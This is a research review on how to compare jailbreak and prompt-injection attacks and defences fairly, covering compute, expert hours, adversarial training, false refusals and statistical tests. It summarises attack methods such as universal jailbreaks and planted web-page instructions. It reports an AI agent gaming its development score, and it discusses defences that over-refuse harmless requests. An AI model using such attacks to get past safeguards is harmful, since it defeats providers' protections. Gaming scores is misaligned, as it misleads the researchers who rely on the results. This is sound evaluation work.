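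The two development runs scored 75% and 80% (30 and 32 of 40 requests), even though the second agent had no access to the first one's findings and arrived at a very different method. A high score was therefore not a fluke of one run. But the researchers picked the winning method from each run in the same way and on the same 40 requests, so the agreement between the runs is little help in estimating how much this selection inflated the scores.

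A more direct check is to compare losses on the development targets with losses on held-out targets. These are the results for random outputs on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Attack | Development loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same method after tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Written by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Written by GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
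| Written by GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

Tuning lowered the older method's development loss by 2.08 but its held-out loss by only 1.57, so about a quarter of the gain was specific to the development targets. The attack from GLM-5.1 halved the untuned method's loss during development and then kept very little of that lead. The attacks from Claude and Kimi held up well, which is good evidence that their improvement was real. (The GPT-5.5 row leaves out a shortcut that exploited the way the researchers had set up the task.)

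Development against the safeguard used only one request, and the ranking on that request was misleading. In the main results, the three leading older methods had lower losses on it (0.01 to 0.03) than the agents' winning attacks (0.30 and 0.13), but the order was reversed on the held-out requests.

Using a single request also made it easy for the agent to game the score. When it ran out of real improvements in the first run, it tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest, which is selection bias. Later it reused earlier results, as described above. The development loss fell from about 1.19 to 0.60 and then to 0.03, but results on the held-out requests did not improve. At least 92 of the 189 versions used these two strategies, which may be why the main text counts only 100.

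Timm and colleagues tested jailbreaks in stages to avoid selecting ones that had succeeded by chance. They wanted universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cyberattacks. A candidate first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72. The full set presumably includes the 32 requests from the earlier stages, so the final test isn't fully independent of them. Even so, a candidate with a true attack success rate of 60% would pass it less than 1% of the time.

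### Counting expert hours

People still develop many of the strongest attacks, and their time is harder to count than FLOPs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 report compares two models released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse requests. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The experts eventually found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested.

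The fortyfold increase doesn't show how much is due to better safeguards and how much to the lack of an existing attack. Against the first model, the experts used a public attack, so others had already done most of the development. Against the second, they had to invent one. If they had published it, another expert might have broken the second model in 10 minutes too. Most of the 7 hours went into development (D), while the 10 minutes were mostly spent finding and applying a known method. Still, known attacks no longer sufficed, which is a real improvement.

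Once a universal jailbreak exists, attackers can reuse it, so the development time per request falls quickly. Seven hours of work divided over 1,000 harmful requests is about 25 seconds per request. A long development time therefore protects mainly against attackers who lack the skill or patience to develop a working jailbreak, or whose access the provider cuts off soon after they succeed.

Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, but it still revealed large differences. Across providers, the times for their latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. On one model, biological requests took about 5 hours to unlock and other harmful requests about 10 minutes, so the time an expert needs for a model's best-protected topic is a poor guide to the time needed for its other topics.

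Developers and competition organisers tend to publish the total effort of everyone who tried. The title of Anthropic's 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, a set of safeguard models, mentions "thousands of hours of red teaming" (attacking a system to test it). If 100 people work for ten hours each and one of them succeeds at the end, the total is 1,000 hours but the successful attack took ten. The total is evidence of how hard people looked, while the time to first success is closer to what one attacker would need.

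Prize money is an even weaker measure of labour. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the prize fund averaged $500 per challenge but less than $40 per participant. Most of the work was presumably unpaid, so the prize fund is a poor guide to what it would cost to hire people to develop the same attacks.

### Do hours compare across teams?

Counting an expert's hours leaves out the years of practice behind them. Timm and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI, provide a rare measurement of how much that practice helps. In June and July 2026 they built jailbreaks from 67 known building blocks. A program combined the blocks at random to make 1,000 candidates, and one experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. They counted a candidate as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of requests in at least one of five domains.

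| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Universal among 1,000 random candidates | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Universal among the expert's 500 | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) |
| Increase in the share that worked | 12-fold | 26-fold |

The expert hadn't tuned the candidates to Grok or Gemini, but knowing what usually works made them 12 to 26 times as likely to succeed as candidates from the random search. It also narrowed the apparent gap between the two models. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random search, but only 1.7 times as many with the expert's candidates. No candidate from either source worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

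Timm and colleagues also estimate that the random search cost $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These prices are the cost of running the models divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude almost all of D and all labour. The researchers say the prices are meaningful for comparing models but aren't what an attacker without the toolkit would pay. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the study, likewise says they don't represent a market price.

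Even with the same toolkit, the cost depends on how well the attacker searches. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one reliable jailbreak for chemical requests on Grok costs $102 if the attacker screens each candidate on eight requests before testing it thoroughly, and $719 without screening. Across the two models and the domains where they found jailbreaks, screening cuts the cost by a factor of roughly 5 to 11. The method of calculation matters just as much. For cyberattacks on Grok, the summary gives $24, the average over all the jailbreaks found, but the estimate for an attacker who wants only one is $206.

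Two measures of the effort needed to jailbreak GPT-5.6 differ widely. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one by their random method, if any exists, would cost more than $14,200. But Penligent, a security vendor, reports from OpenAI's documentation that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of tests before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. These results can both be right, because OpenAI had blocked the specific attacks reported to it before the launch, and FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Still, someone who saw only the dollar figure could conclude that breaking the model requires many thousands of dollars, when a skilled team had needed only hours against earlier versions.

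Comparing a single team's hours over time removes some of these differences, but not all. Davies says the institute's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time the defences improved. A defence that takes a more experienced team with better tools seven hours to break is stronger than one that took the same team seven hours a year earlier, so the institute's times could understate the progress of safeguards. They could also overstate it, because a public attack gave the team a head start on the first model.

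The attacker's skill relative to the model may also matter. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, found that for a fixed target, the success of attacker models follows an S-shaped curve as their capability rises relative to the target's. A modest difference in skill therefore changes the success rate a lot in the steep middle of the curve and very little at either end. The study forecasts that people, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, will become less effective attackers as models improve.

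The institute's data give this forecast only weak support so far. In a public competition with human attackers, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the differences to how much work developers had put into their safeguards. On that evidence, a rise in expert hours from one model to the next is a better indication of the developer's effort than of the model's intelligence, provided that the attackers' skill and starting knowledge haven't changed.

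## Does extra computing help the attacker or the defender more?

A developer can put extra computing into defence by training a model for longer against attacks, using a larger model, or letting the model compute for longer before each answer. A defence may therefore do well in a test simply because it used more computing. The most thorough study to vary both sides' computing found that extra computing helped the attacker more than the defender at every model size. Defenders have had better results from extra computing in other settings, but often with drawbacks for ordinary users.

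### Training a model against attacks

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* covers ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks were mainly classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, or which of two conversations is less harmful. A program can check the labels, and even very small models can do most of these tasks. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct label into a wrong one.

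Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, a gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. The Qwen2.5 chat models had already had safety training, and in tests with harmful requests the larger ones were consistently harder to attack.

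The defence was adversarial training. In each round, the researchers added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary data usually held steady or improved, so the gain in robustness didn't come from making the model a worse classifier.

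Larger models needed fewer rounds but more FLOPs than smaller ones to reach a given level of robustness. Which size looks more robust therefore depends on whether the models are compared at equal rounds or equal FLOPs.

### Reading an exchange rate

After each amount of adversarial training, the researchers estimated how much compute the attack needed to succeed on 2% of examples. They plotted the two amounts against each other on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot means that

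A = k × D^b,

where A is the attack compute per example, D is the total compute for adversarial training, b is the slope and k is a constant. Doubling D multiplies A by 2^b. This factor is the exchange rate, the increase in attack compute that cancels a doubling of defence compute.

If the slope is 1, the attacker has to double their compute each time the defender does. The measured slopes were below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could keep up with less than a doubling. With a hypothetical slope of 0.6, the attacker needs only about 1.5 times as much compute after each doubling by the defender. A defender who wants to make attacks require ten times as much compute needs about 46 times as much training.

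This result compares growth rates, not total compute. A is the compute used to attack one example, while D is used once and protects against every attack. Based on the study's training schedule, adversarial training of a model with a billion parameters takes roughly as much compute as 400 to 500 of the longest single attacks in the tests. If D is 500 times A and the slope is 0.6, doubling D adds 500A to the defender's total and about 0.5A per example to the attacker's. An attacker with more than about 1,000 examples to attack would therefore have to add more compute than the defender did. At the 2% threshold, an attacker who uses A on each example succeeds on only one in 50, so each success takes about 50A.

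Attacks on larger models took more compute relative to adversarial training. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model on a single email would take more compute than all of its adversarial training, which would be a huge advantage for the defender.

The trend is a weak basis for a forecast, though. It comes from classifiers with at most 6.7 billion parameters, trained against the same attack later used to test them. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attacker's text appeared slightly earlier in the message. When it appeared at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect a model of any size, and an adaptive attacker would put the text there. However, the researchers note that more efficient forms of adversarial training exist, which could reduce the compute a defender needs to offset the attacker's.

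### Computing during each answer

A developer can also strengthen a model after training by letting it reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model against the attacks. In some tests the model solved a sum while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled, and in others it answered a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. For a fixed attack budget, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

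Longer reasoning didn't help nearly as much with harmful requests. An attacker model allowed up to 25 attempts usually needed only a few, however long the target reasoned. The researchers attributed this to ambiguity, because the attacker could reword a request until answering it no longer clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while the judge still counted the answer as a success. If they are right, the result reflects how success was defined more than it reflects the model.

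Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they had been given. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers then tested each level with 80 prompts that had worked at the other levels. The prompts succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Part of that gap may come from the choice of prompts, because all the prompts tested at the lowest level had already worked against longer reasoning.

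Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. One attack made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to manipulate. At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open models. QwQ-32B resisted about 35% of simple prompt injections with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. The token count doubled 7.3 times over that range, so each doubling lowered the attack success rate by an average of 5.5 percentage points. Resistance to harmful requests barely changed.

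The benefit also depended on what the attacker could see. As one model's reasoning grew longer, the share of cases in which it contained nothing the attacker wanted fell from about 90% to below 20%. Wu and colleagues accept that this matters little for most prompt injections, where the attacker wants to change the final output. It matters much more if the reasoning contains a secret or dangerous instructions, or if the model can use tools while it reasons. In a simulation of tool use, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

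Stronger attacks reduce the benefit further. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that images altered to mislead a different model fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and still 39% with the most reasoning tested. They suggest that computing at answer time helps only if training has prepared the model for similar inputs. To test this, they attacked three vision models with different amounts of adversarial training. Adding an instruction to ignore any text in the image made the attack much harder on the most heavily trained model, but made little difference on the second and didn't help the one with no adversarial training. An estimate of how much protection extra reasoning gives may therefore hold only for models with similar training.

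Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning adds compute to every answer, including answers to harmless questions. For a model with 32 billion parameters, generating 16,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, compared with 6 × 10¹² for 100 tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, the user waits 160 seconds instead of one. Longer reasoning can also inflate a model's robustness as measured in FLOPs, here by a factor of up to 160, just as useless arithmetic can.

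### The capability of the attacker model

The attacker model's capability is a resource too, and Panfilov and colleagues estimated how much it matters. They removed the safety training from 22 open models, so that they would agree to attack, and tested attackers against 29 targets in all. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and defined the capability gap as

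gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The gap is zero when the two models score the same and positive when the attacker scores higher. For a typical target, they found

logit(ASR) ≈ 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The ASR here is the best result from four attacks, with up to 25 attempts per request. Against a target that scores 62%, the formula gives an ASR of 9% for an attacker that scores 40%, 31% for one that scores 62%, and 68% for one that scores 80%. Two studies of the same defence could therefore reach opposite conclusions just by using different attacker models.

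A target's resistance to attack may partly reflect the money and effort spent on defending it, rather than its capability. The target's score explained 83% of the variation in the highest ASR against it, but only after the researchers excluded four early Llama models that were much harder to attack than their scores predicted. They suspect that these models had unusually heavy safety training. They wanted to use the FLOPs spent on safety training as another measure of defence, but developers rarely disclose them, so outsiders usually can't compare two commercial models at equal defence budgets.

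A more capable feedback model also helps the attacker, but only when attempts are few. It improved the ASR when the attacker could submit only its top-ranked prompt, but made almost no difference when all 25 prompts counted.

### What a defence costs its users

Three of the four early Llama models belong to the Llama 2 family, which has a reputation for refusing harmless requests. Such refusals are the most visible drawback of a defence. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports these refusals, lost accuracy and extra computing for 11 defences on six open models. Their unsafe requests contained no jailbreaks, so the results show how cautious a defence is, not how well it withstands an attacker.

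Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, blocked the most. It cut the share of unsafe requests that Gemma-2-9B accepted from 11% to zero, but the model then refused more than half of a set of safe questions containing alarming words. Having the model paraphrase each request before answering caused few unnecessary refusals, but on Llama 3.1 it raised the acceptance of unsafe requests from 7.5% to 31.5%. A simple filter for odd-looking text left accuracy on difficult questions almost unchanged but rejected many ordinary requests. SmoothLLM, which runs the model several times per request, added the most computing, which acceptance and refusal rates don't measure.

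Some side effects of defences appear only in particular kinds of use. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. An undefended Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. The rate was 90% with StruQ and 34% with an early version of SecAlign, although both defended models refused the first question no more than 6% of the time. Both defences teach a model to disregard a second task in the material it reads, so these refusals are partly the intended behaviour applied where it isn't wanted. The model would still seem broken to a user who asked two questions, and a test with one question per prompt would not detect the problem.

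### Winning by refusing more

Suppose a model answers 60% of harmful requests under attack and refuses 5% of harmless ones. A developer adds a defence that refuses half of all requests at random. The ASR falls to 30%, and the share of harmless requests refused rises to 5% + 0.5 × 95%, or 52.5%. By ASR alone, this defence looks better than one that reaches 35% with hardly any extra refusals. A persistent attacker could also get past it by retrying. If the model always answers the same 60% of requests when they aren't randomly refused, five tries bring the ASR back to 58%.

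Real defences show a milder form of this. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested nine defences on four open reasoning models and measured how often the models complied with harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. None of the 36 combinations lowered both rates. Turning on reasoning also failed to improve any model on both harmful and harmless prompts, and it left the usual outcome unchanged for at least 70% of prompts.

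A simple model can separate better judgement from greater caution. Imagine that a language model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a cut-off. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

d = z(share of harmful refused) − z(share of harmless refused),

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Moving the cut-off changes both shares but not d. Undefended Qwen3-8B refused 13.1% of harmful prompts and 6.0% of harmless ones, so d = −1.12 + 1.55 = 0.43. The last column of the table uses this formula to estimate the ASR if every version refused 44.6% of harmless prompts, as the one trained with ThinkSafe did.

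| Qwen3-8B with | ASR | Harmless prompts refused | Estimated ASR at 44.6% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 31% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 26% |
| STAR1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 42% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 55% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 39% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 50% |
| No defence | 86.9% | 6.0% | 38% |

ThinkSafe lowered the ASR by 56 points, but the undefended model would achieve about 49 points of that drop if it refused as often. RAPO has a higher ASR than ThinkSafe, but its ASR would be lower if both refused equally often. STAR1, STAIR and R1-ACT look far better than no defence in the second column but worse in the last, so by this estimate their advantage came only from refusing more requests of all kinds.

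The figure for the undefended model is the least reliable, because it is extrapolated from 6% refusals to 44.6% and relies heavily on the bell curves. The comparison between ThinkSafe, STAR1 and STAIR hardly depends on the curves, because all three refused about 45% of harmless prompts. Their success rates still ranged from 30.9% to 53.8%.

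## How to run and report a fair comparison

Researchers have to plan most of a fair comparison before they measure anything, because they can rarely correct for unequal conditions afterwards. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their critique of attack success rates because reanalysing the existing logs wasn't enough.

### The procedure

1. State the claim before running anything. It should specify the attacker's access, the budget, what counts as success and the one comparison that will decide the matter. Two attacks, two target outputs and three budgets allow 12 comparisons between a pair of defences. If the defences were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Choosing the deciding comparison in advance stops researchers from picking whichever one came out well.

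2. Fix the goals, the target output and the judge. Otherwise one defence may get easier goals or a stricter judge. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found evaluations that used as few as 40 requests, and many studies don't properly explain how they chose their subset. Beyer and colleagues also ran ten attacks on 25 models and had two widely used judges score the same 5.3 million responses. The gap between the two judges' ASRs reached 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. They recommend that people check about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence.

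3. Run every attack on every defence, using the same code. If each defence faces only its own attack, nobody can tell a strong defence from a weak attack, so an attack tailored to defence A should run on B too. The code matters because small details have large effects. Beyer and colleagues ran a standard gradient-based attack on Llama-2-7B with and without allowing for an invisible space that the model puts at the start of each response. The ASR was 91% with the space and 63% without it. On Llama-3.1-8B, five reasonable setups gave rates from 71% to 85%, and a setup without a system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model) gave 47%.

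4. Give each pair of attack and defence the same tuning allowance, such as 50 trials on a set of development goals. If an AI agent rewrites the attack, the allowance should cover the agent's tokens too. An attack tuned only on A would make A look weaker relative to B than it is.

5. Measure the final versions once, on held-out goals. Scores on the development goals are partly luck, because researchers keep the versions that did best on them.

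6. Plot success against FLOPs and, separately, against target calls. A single budget can favour either side, and an attack can save on calls by using more FLOPs. One run is enough for both curves if the log records the call and the FLOP count at which the attack first succeeded on each goal. (This doesn't work for attacks that plan their search around the total budget.) Beyer and colleagues note that researchers usually run the standard gradient attack for its full default number of steps. This makes it look inefficient, though it can reach high success rates with far fewer.

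7. Match false refusals. If the defences have adjustable cut-offs, set them so that each defence blocks the same share of harmless requests, and if they don't, report both rates. This prevents a defence from winning just by refusing more. The test is cheap because it takes only one response per harmless request.

8. Report uncertainty with a paired test, which compares the defences goal by goal. An unpaired test treats the two sets of results as if they came from unrelated goals, so it can miss a real difference.

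### How a paired test works

Public sets of harmful requests commonly contain only 100 to 500 prompts. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Intervals this wide will overlap unless the two defences being compared have very different success rates.

A paired test can often detect smaller differences than an unpaired one. McNemar's test, the standard choice here, uses only the goals on which the results differ, because a goal that the attack achieves on both defences, or on neither, doesn't help to rank them. Suppose the attack succeeds only on defence A for *b* goals and only on defence B for *c* goals. If the defences were equally good, each of these goals would be equally likely to fall in either group. The p-value is the chance that *b* + *c* fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as *b* to *c*.

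Beyer and colleagues give an example that shows why the results for each goal matter. OpenAI had reported that its o1 model did better than earlier models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. On a public set of 250 harmless prompts, o1 responded correctly to 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 222, according to numbers that Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart. They used an unpaired test, which gave p = 0.12, and concluded that this set alone couldn't support the claim. (They accept the claim overall, because OpenAI also had larger internal tests.)

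Both models were tested on the same prompts, so a paired test would have been more suitable, but it needs the results for each prompt, not just the totals. If the difference of ten came from ten prompts that only o1 got right and none that only Claude got right, the test would give p = 0.002. If it came from 28 prompts that only o1 got right and 18 that only Claude got right, the test would give p = 0.18.

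A small p-value doesn't rule out bias in the judge. On 313 harmful requests, an automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe (p = 0.004). Human judges rated 92% and 90% as safe (p = 0.38).

Many attacks involve randomness, so a second run on the same goals would give somewhat different results. Researchers can repeat the experiment with several random seeds and average the results for each goal. They can then estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of goals, keeping both defences' results for each goal together.

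### An invented example

Suppose that A and B are two filters that look for planted instructions in the documents an AI assistant reads. Their developers have published these results:

- Filter A: an attack that tries random variations of an instruction made the assistant leak a file in 12% of cases, with 10 target calls per document.
- Filter B: an attack in which a language model rewrites the instruction made the assistant print a chosen word in 52% of cases, with 100 target calls per document.

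A naive reader would say that A is more than four times as good.

A research team now tests both filters in front of the same assistant. It announces in advance that the deciding comparison will be how often each filter leaks under the rewriting attack with 100 calls. Each attack gets 50 tuning trials on each filter, and the team sets both filters to block 5% of harmless documents. It measures the results on 200 held-out documents. Each cell gives the ASR on filter A, then on filter B.

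| Attack | Target output | 1 call (A / B) | 10 calls (A / B) | 100 calls (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | One word | 6% / 15% | 27% / 31% | 71% / 44% |
| Random variation | Leaked file | 2% / 7% | 12% / 14% | 46% / 25% |
| Rewriting | One word | 9% / 21% | 48% / 36% | 85% / 52% |
| Rewriting | Leaked file | 4% / 12% | 29% / 21% | 68% / 31% |

Both published figures were correct, but they were measured under different conditions. Under A's test conditions, B's rate is 14%, almost the same as A's 12%. Under B's test conditions, A's rate is 85%, far worse than B's 52%.

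Whether A or B looks more robust depends on the budget. Both attacks do better against B with one call and against A with 100 calls. With ten calls, random variation does slightly better against B, while rewriting does better against A. This pattern would arise if B failed almost at once on a few documents, while A had a small chance of failing on nearly every document.

In the deciding comparison, the attack succeeded against filter A on 136 documents and against filter B on 62, including 52 where it succeeded against both. That leaves 84 documents where it succeeded only against A and 10 where it succeeded only against B. That split is far too uneven to be chance, and the 95% interval for the difference is 29 to 45 percentage points. By contrast, under random variation with ten calls, the leak rates of 12% and 14% correspond to 24 and 28 documents. If 14 documents leaked through both filters,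 the split would be 10 to 14, with p = 0.54, so the team couldn't say which filter was better under those conditions.

The results still support the claim that an attacker with 100 calls per document, using the better of these two attacks, leaks files less often past B than past A when both filters block 5% of harmless documents. The two filters are the same size, so each call takes the same compute with either one, and using FLOPs instead of calls would not change which filter does better in any cell. If B were a much larger model, it would look better in a plot against FLOPs than in one against calls.

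### When one curve is below the other

One defence dominates another if its ASR is at least as low at every budget, under every attack and for every target output, and lower in at least one case. Dominance lets a reader rank two defences without deciding which budget or attack matters most. The ranking covers only the conditions tested, so a new attack could reverse it. In the invented example, neither filter dominates. If the team had tested only the rewriting attack, with 10 and 100 calls, B would have appeared to dominate.

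When the curves cross, researchers should say roughly where, and which defence is better on each side. The curves for the rewriting attack cross between 1 and 10 calls, and those for random variation between 10 and 100. A company that suspends accounts after two or three suspicious requests might therefore prefer defence A, while one whose attackers can retry many times should prefer defence B.

An average over the whole table would hide this, and it would also depend on which budgets the team included. The average ASR over all 12 conditions is 34% for A and 26% for B, which favours B. Without the 100-call column, the averages are 17% for A and 20% for B, which favours A.

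Comparisons between attacks work the same way, except that a higher success rate is better. One attack dominates another if it succeeds at least as often at every budget, whether one counts FLOPs or target calls. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. If both differ, they consider most comparisons meaningless unless one attack does better on every measure.

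### Ranking from published numbers alone

Most readers can't rerun the experiments, so they rely on published rates. The safest comparisons come from a single study that changed one thing at a time, for example by running two attacks on one defence, or one attack on a model with and without a defence. *Claudini* compares new and older attacks on OpenAI's safeguard model in this way, except that the attacks were not tuned equally.

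Rates measured under different conditions can also show which of two defences is stronger if every difference favoured the one that did worse. Suppose an attack succeeded on 20% of goals against defence A with 1,000 calls, and on 50% of the same goals against defence B with 100 calls. Extra calls can only add successes, so the rate against A with 100 calls would have been at most 20%, and A would still have done better than B.

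Similar reasoning works for target outputs when success on one implies success on the other. A model that prints a whole sentence has also printed its first word. If an attack made B print the sentence in 50% of cases but made A print the first word in only 20%, it could have made A print the whole sentence in at most 20%. Neither kind of reasoning can rank the safeguard and SecAlign, because the differences between their tests didn't all favour the same defence.

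When neither approach works, the reader should not rank the defences or attacks. In an example from the *Jailbreak Foundry* conference slides, one attack had a published ASR of 82.2% and another had 88.0%, but the first figure was for GPT-4 and the second was for GPT-4o, on a different set of requests. Each figure is still useful evidence of what that attack can do.

The problem is often missing information. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies frequently define the ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code. A reader who can't find out how many responses a study collected for each goal can't soundly rank its results against others.

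### What to report

The table below lists what a study should report so that others can check its ranking or compare it with later work. The last column shows what the team in the invented example might report.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The deciding comparison | Leaks with the rewriting attack and 100 calls |
| Attacker | Access to the model and knowledge of the defence | Sees only outputs, but knows how both filters work |
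| Goals | Number, source and method of selection | 200 held-out documents, drawn at random from office files |
| Success | Target output, judge and the judge's error rates on each defence | A program checks whether the file left the system |
| Defence | Version, settings and false refusals | Both filters block 5% of harmless documents |
| Budget | FLOPs and target calls, with a list of what each includes | Up to 100 calls, including blocked ones |
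| Development | Trials, compute, agent tokens, working hours and starting material for each pair | 50 trials per pair, starting from published code |
| Result | Full curves, number of runs and paired test | 68% on A and 31% on B (difference of 29 to 45 points) |
| Data | The point of first success on each goal | A file with 200 rows for each pair |

The last row takes almost no effort to report and is probably the most useful to other researchers. It lets them recalculate the ASR at any smaller budget, run their own paired tests and leave out goals they consider harmless.

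### What shared benchmarks make equal

Researchers have tried to standardise these tests since 2023, when the AdvBench collection made it common to test attacks with hundreds of harmful instructions. In 2024, HarmBench added clearer rules about attackers and scoring, and JailbreakBench added fixed test settings and reusable records of attacks so that people could track results over time.

Both made it easier to use the same requests and judge. But *Fair ASR* points out that this doesn't equalise the resources each attack may use, and many evaluations still keep each method's original search settings. Beyer and colleagues report that many researchers build their own software because they find the shared tools inflexible, unreliable and hard to understand. Even widely used code, including HarmBench's, often failed to exclude attacks that no real user could type in.

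*Jailbreak Foundry* addresses a different problem, that benchmarks go out of date as new attacks appear. Its researchers use AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code, at an average of 28 minutes per attack. They reproduced 30 attacks and first tested each under its original conditions. The reproduced ASRs averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The typical error was 5.7 points, and individual errors ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high.

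The researchers then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The attack success rate on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%, with an average of 29.5%, and six attacks never succeeded. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b looked much stronger, with an average of 9.13% and no successes for half of the attacks, but one attack still succeeded 82% of the time. An attacker can choose that attack, so the average is a poor guide to the risk.

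The average also depends heavily on the benchmark. The 11 attacks in *Fair ASR* average 38.5% on the same gpt-oss-120b, four times the *Jailbreak Foundry* figure, because the two benchmarks used different attacks, budgets, requests and judges. Results from a common benchmark are comparable with each other, but not with results from another benchmark.

*Jailbreak Foundry* also compared types of attack. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sample many independent variations averaged 50.9%, while attacks that use feedback from the model's responses averaged 26.8%. On GPT-4 the order was reversed, at 45.0% and 71.5%. The paper suggests that feedback helps more on some models than on others.

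That may be true, but the result for GPT-5.1 depends on only five sampling attacks out of 30, and two of those are variants of the same method, scoring 94% and 90%. The other three must have averaged about 23.5%, slightly below the average for attacks that use feedback. Each attack also had its own budget, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of attack type from the effect of the number of tries.

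The main inequality in *Jailbreak Foundry* is in budgets, because each attack keeps its published settings. The paper describes choosing attacks by budget as future work. Tuning is also unequal, because the settings mostly come from tests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An attack that scored 0% on GPT-5.1 might do better after tuning on that model. The study covers no added defences and no white-box attacks.

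A poor reproduction of an attack can also lower its score. For five attacks, the researchers compared code their agents wrote from the paper alone with code the agents wrote with access to the original software. The average attack success rate was 66.5% without the software and 86.3% with it. Anyone who reports that an old attack fails on a new defence should first show that their copy of the attack still works on the model it originally beat.

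### What developers report in system cards

AI developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) is unusually detailed about prompt injection, giving the number of attempts, the share that succeeded and the number of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows results for four models with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding test and 10 in the browser test.

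| Model | Coding, attempts | Coding, scenarios | Browser, attempts | Browser, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |

Reporting both rates matters because they can show very different gaps between models. In the coding test, the share of successful attempts is 12.6 times lower for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded is only 1.8 times lower.

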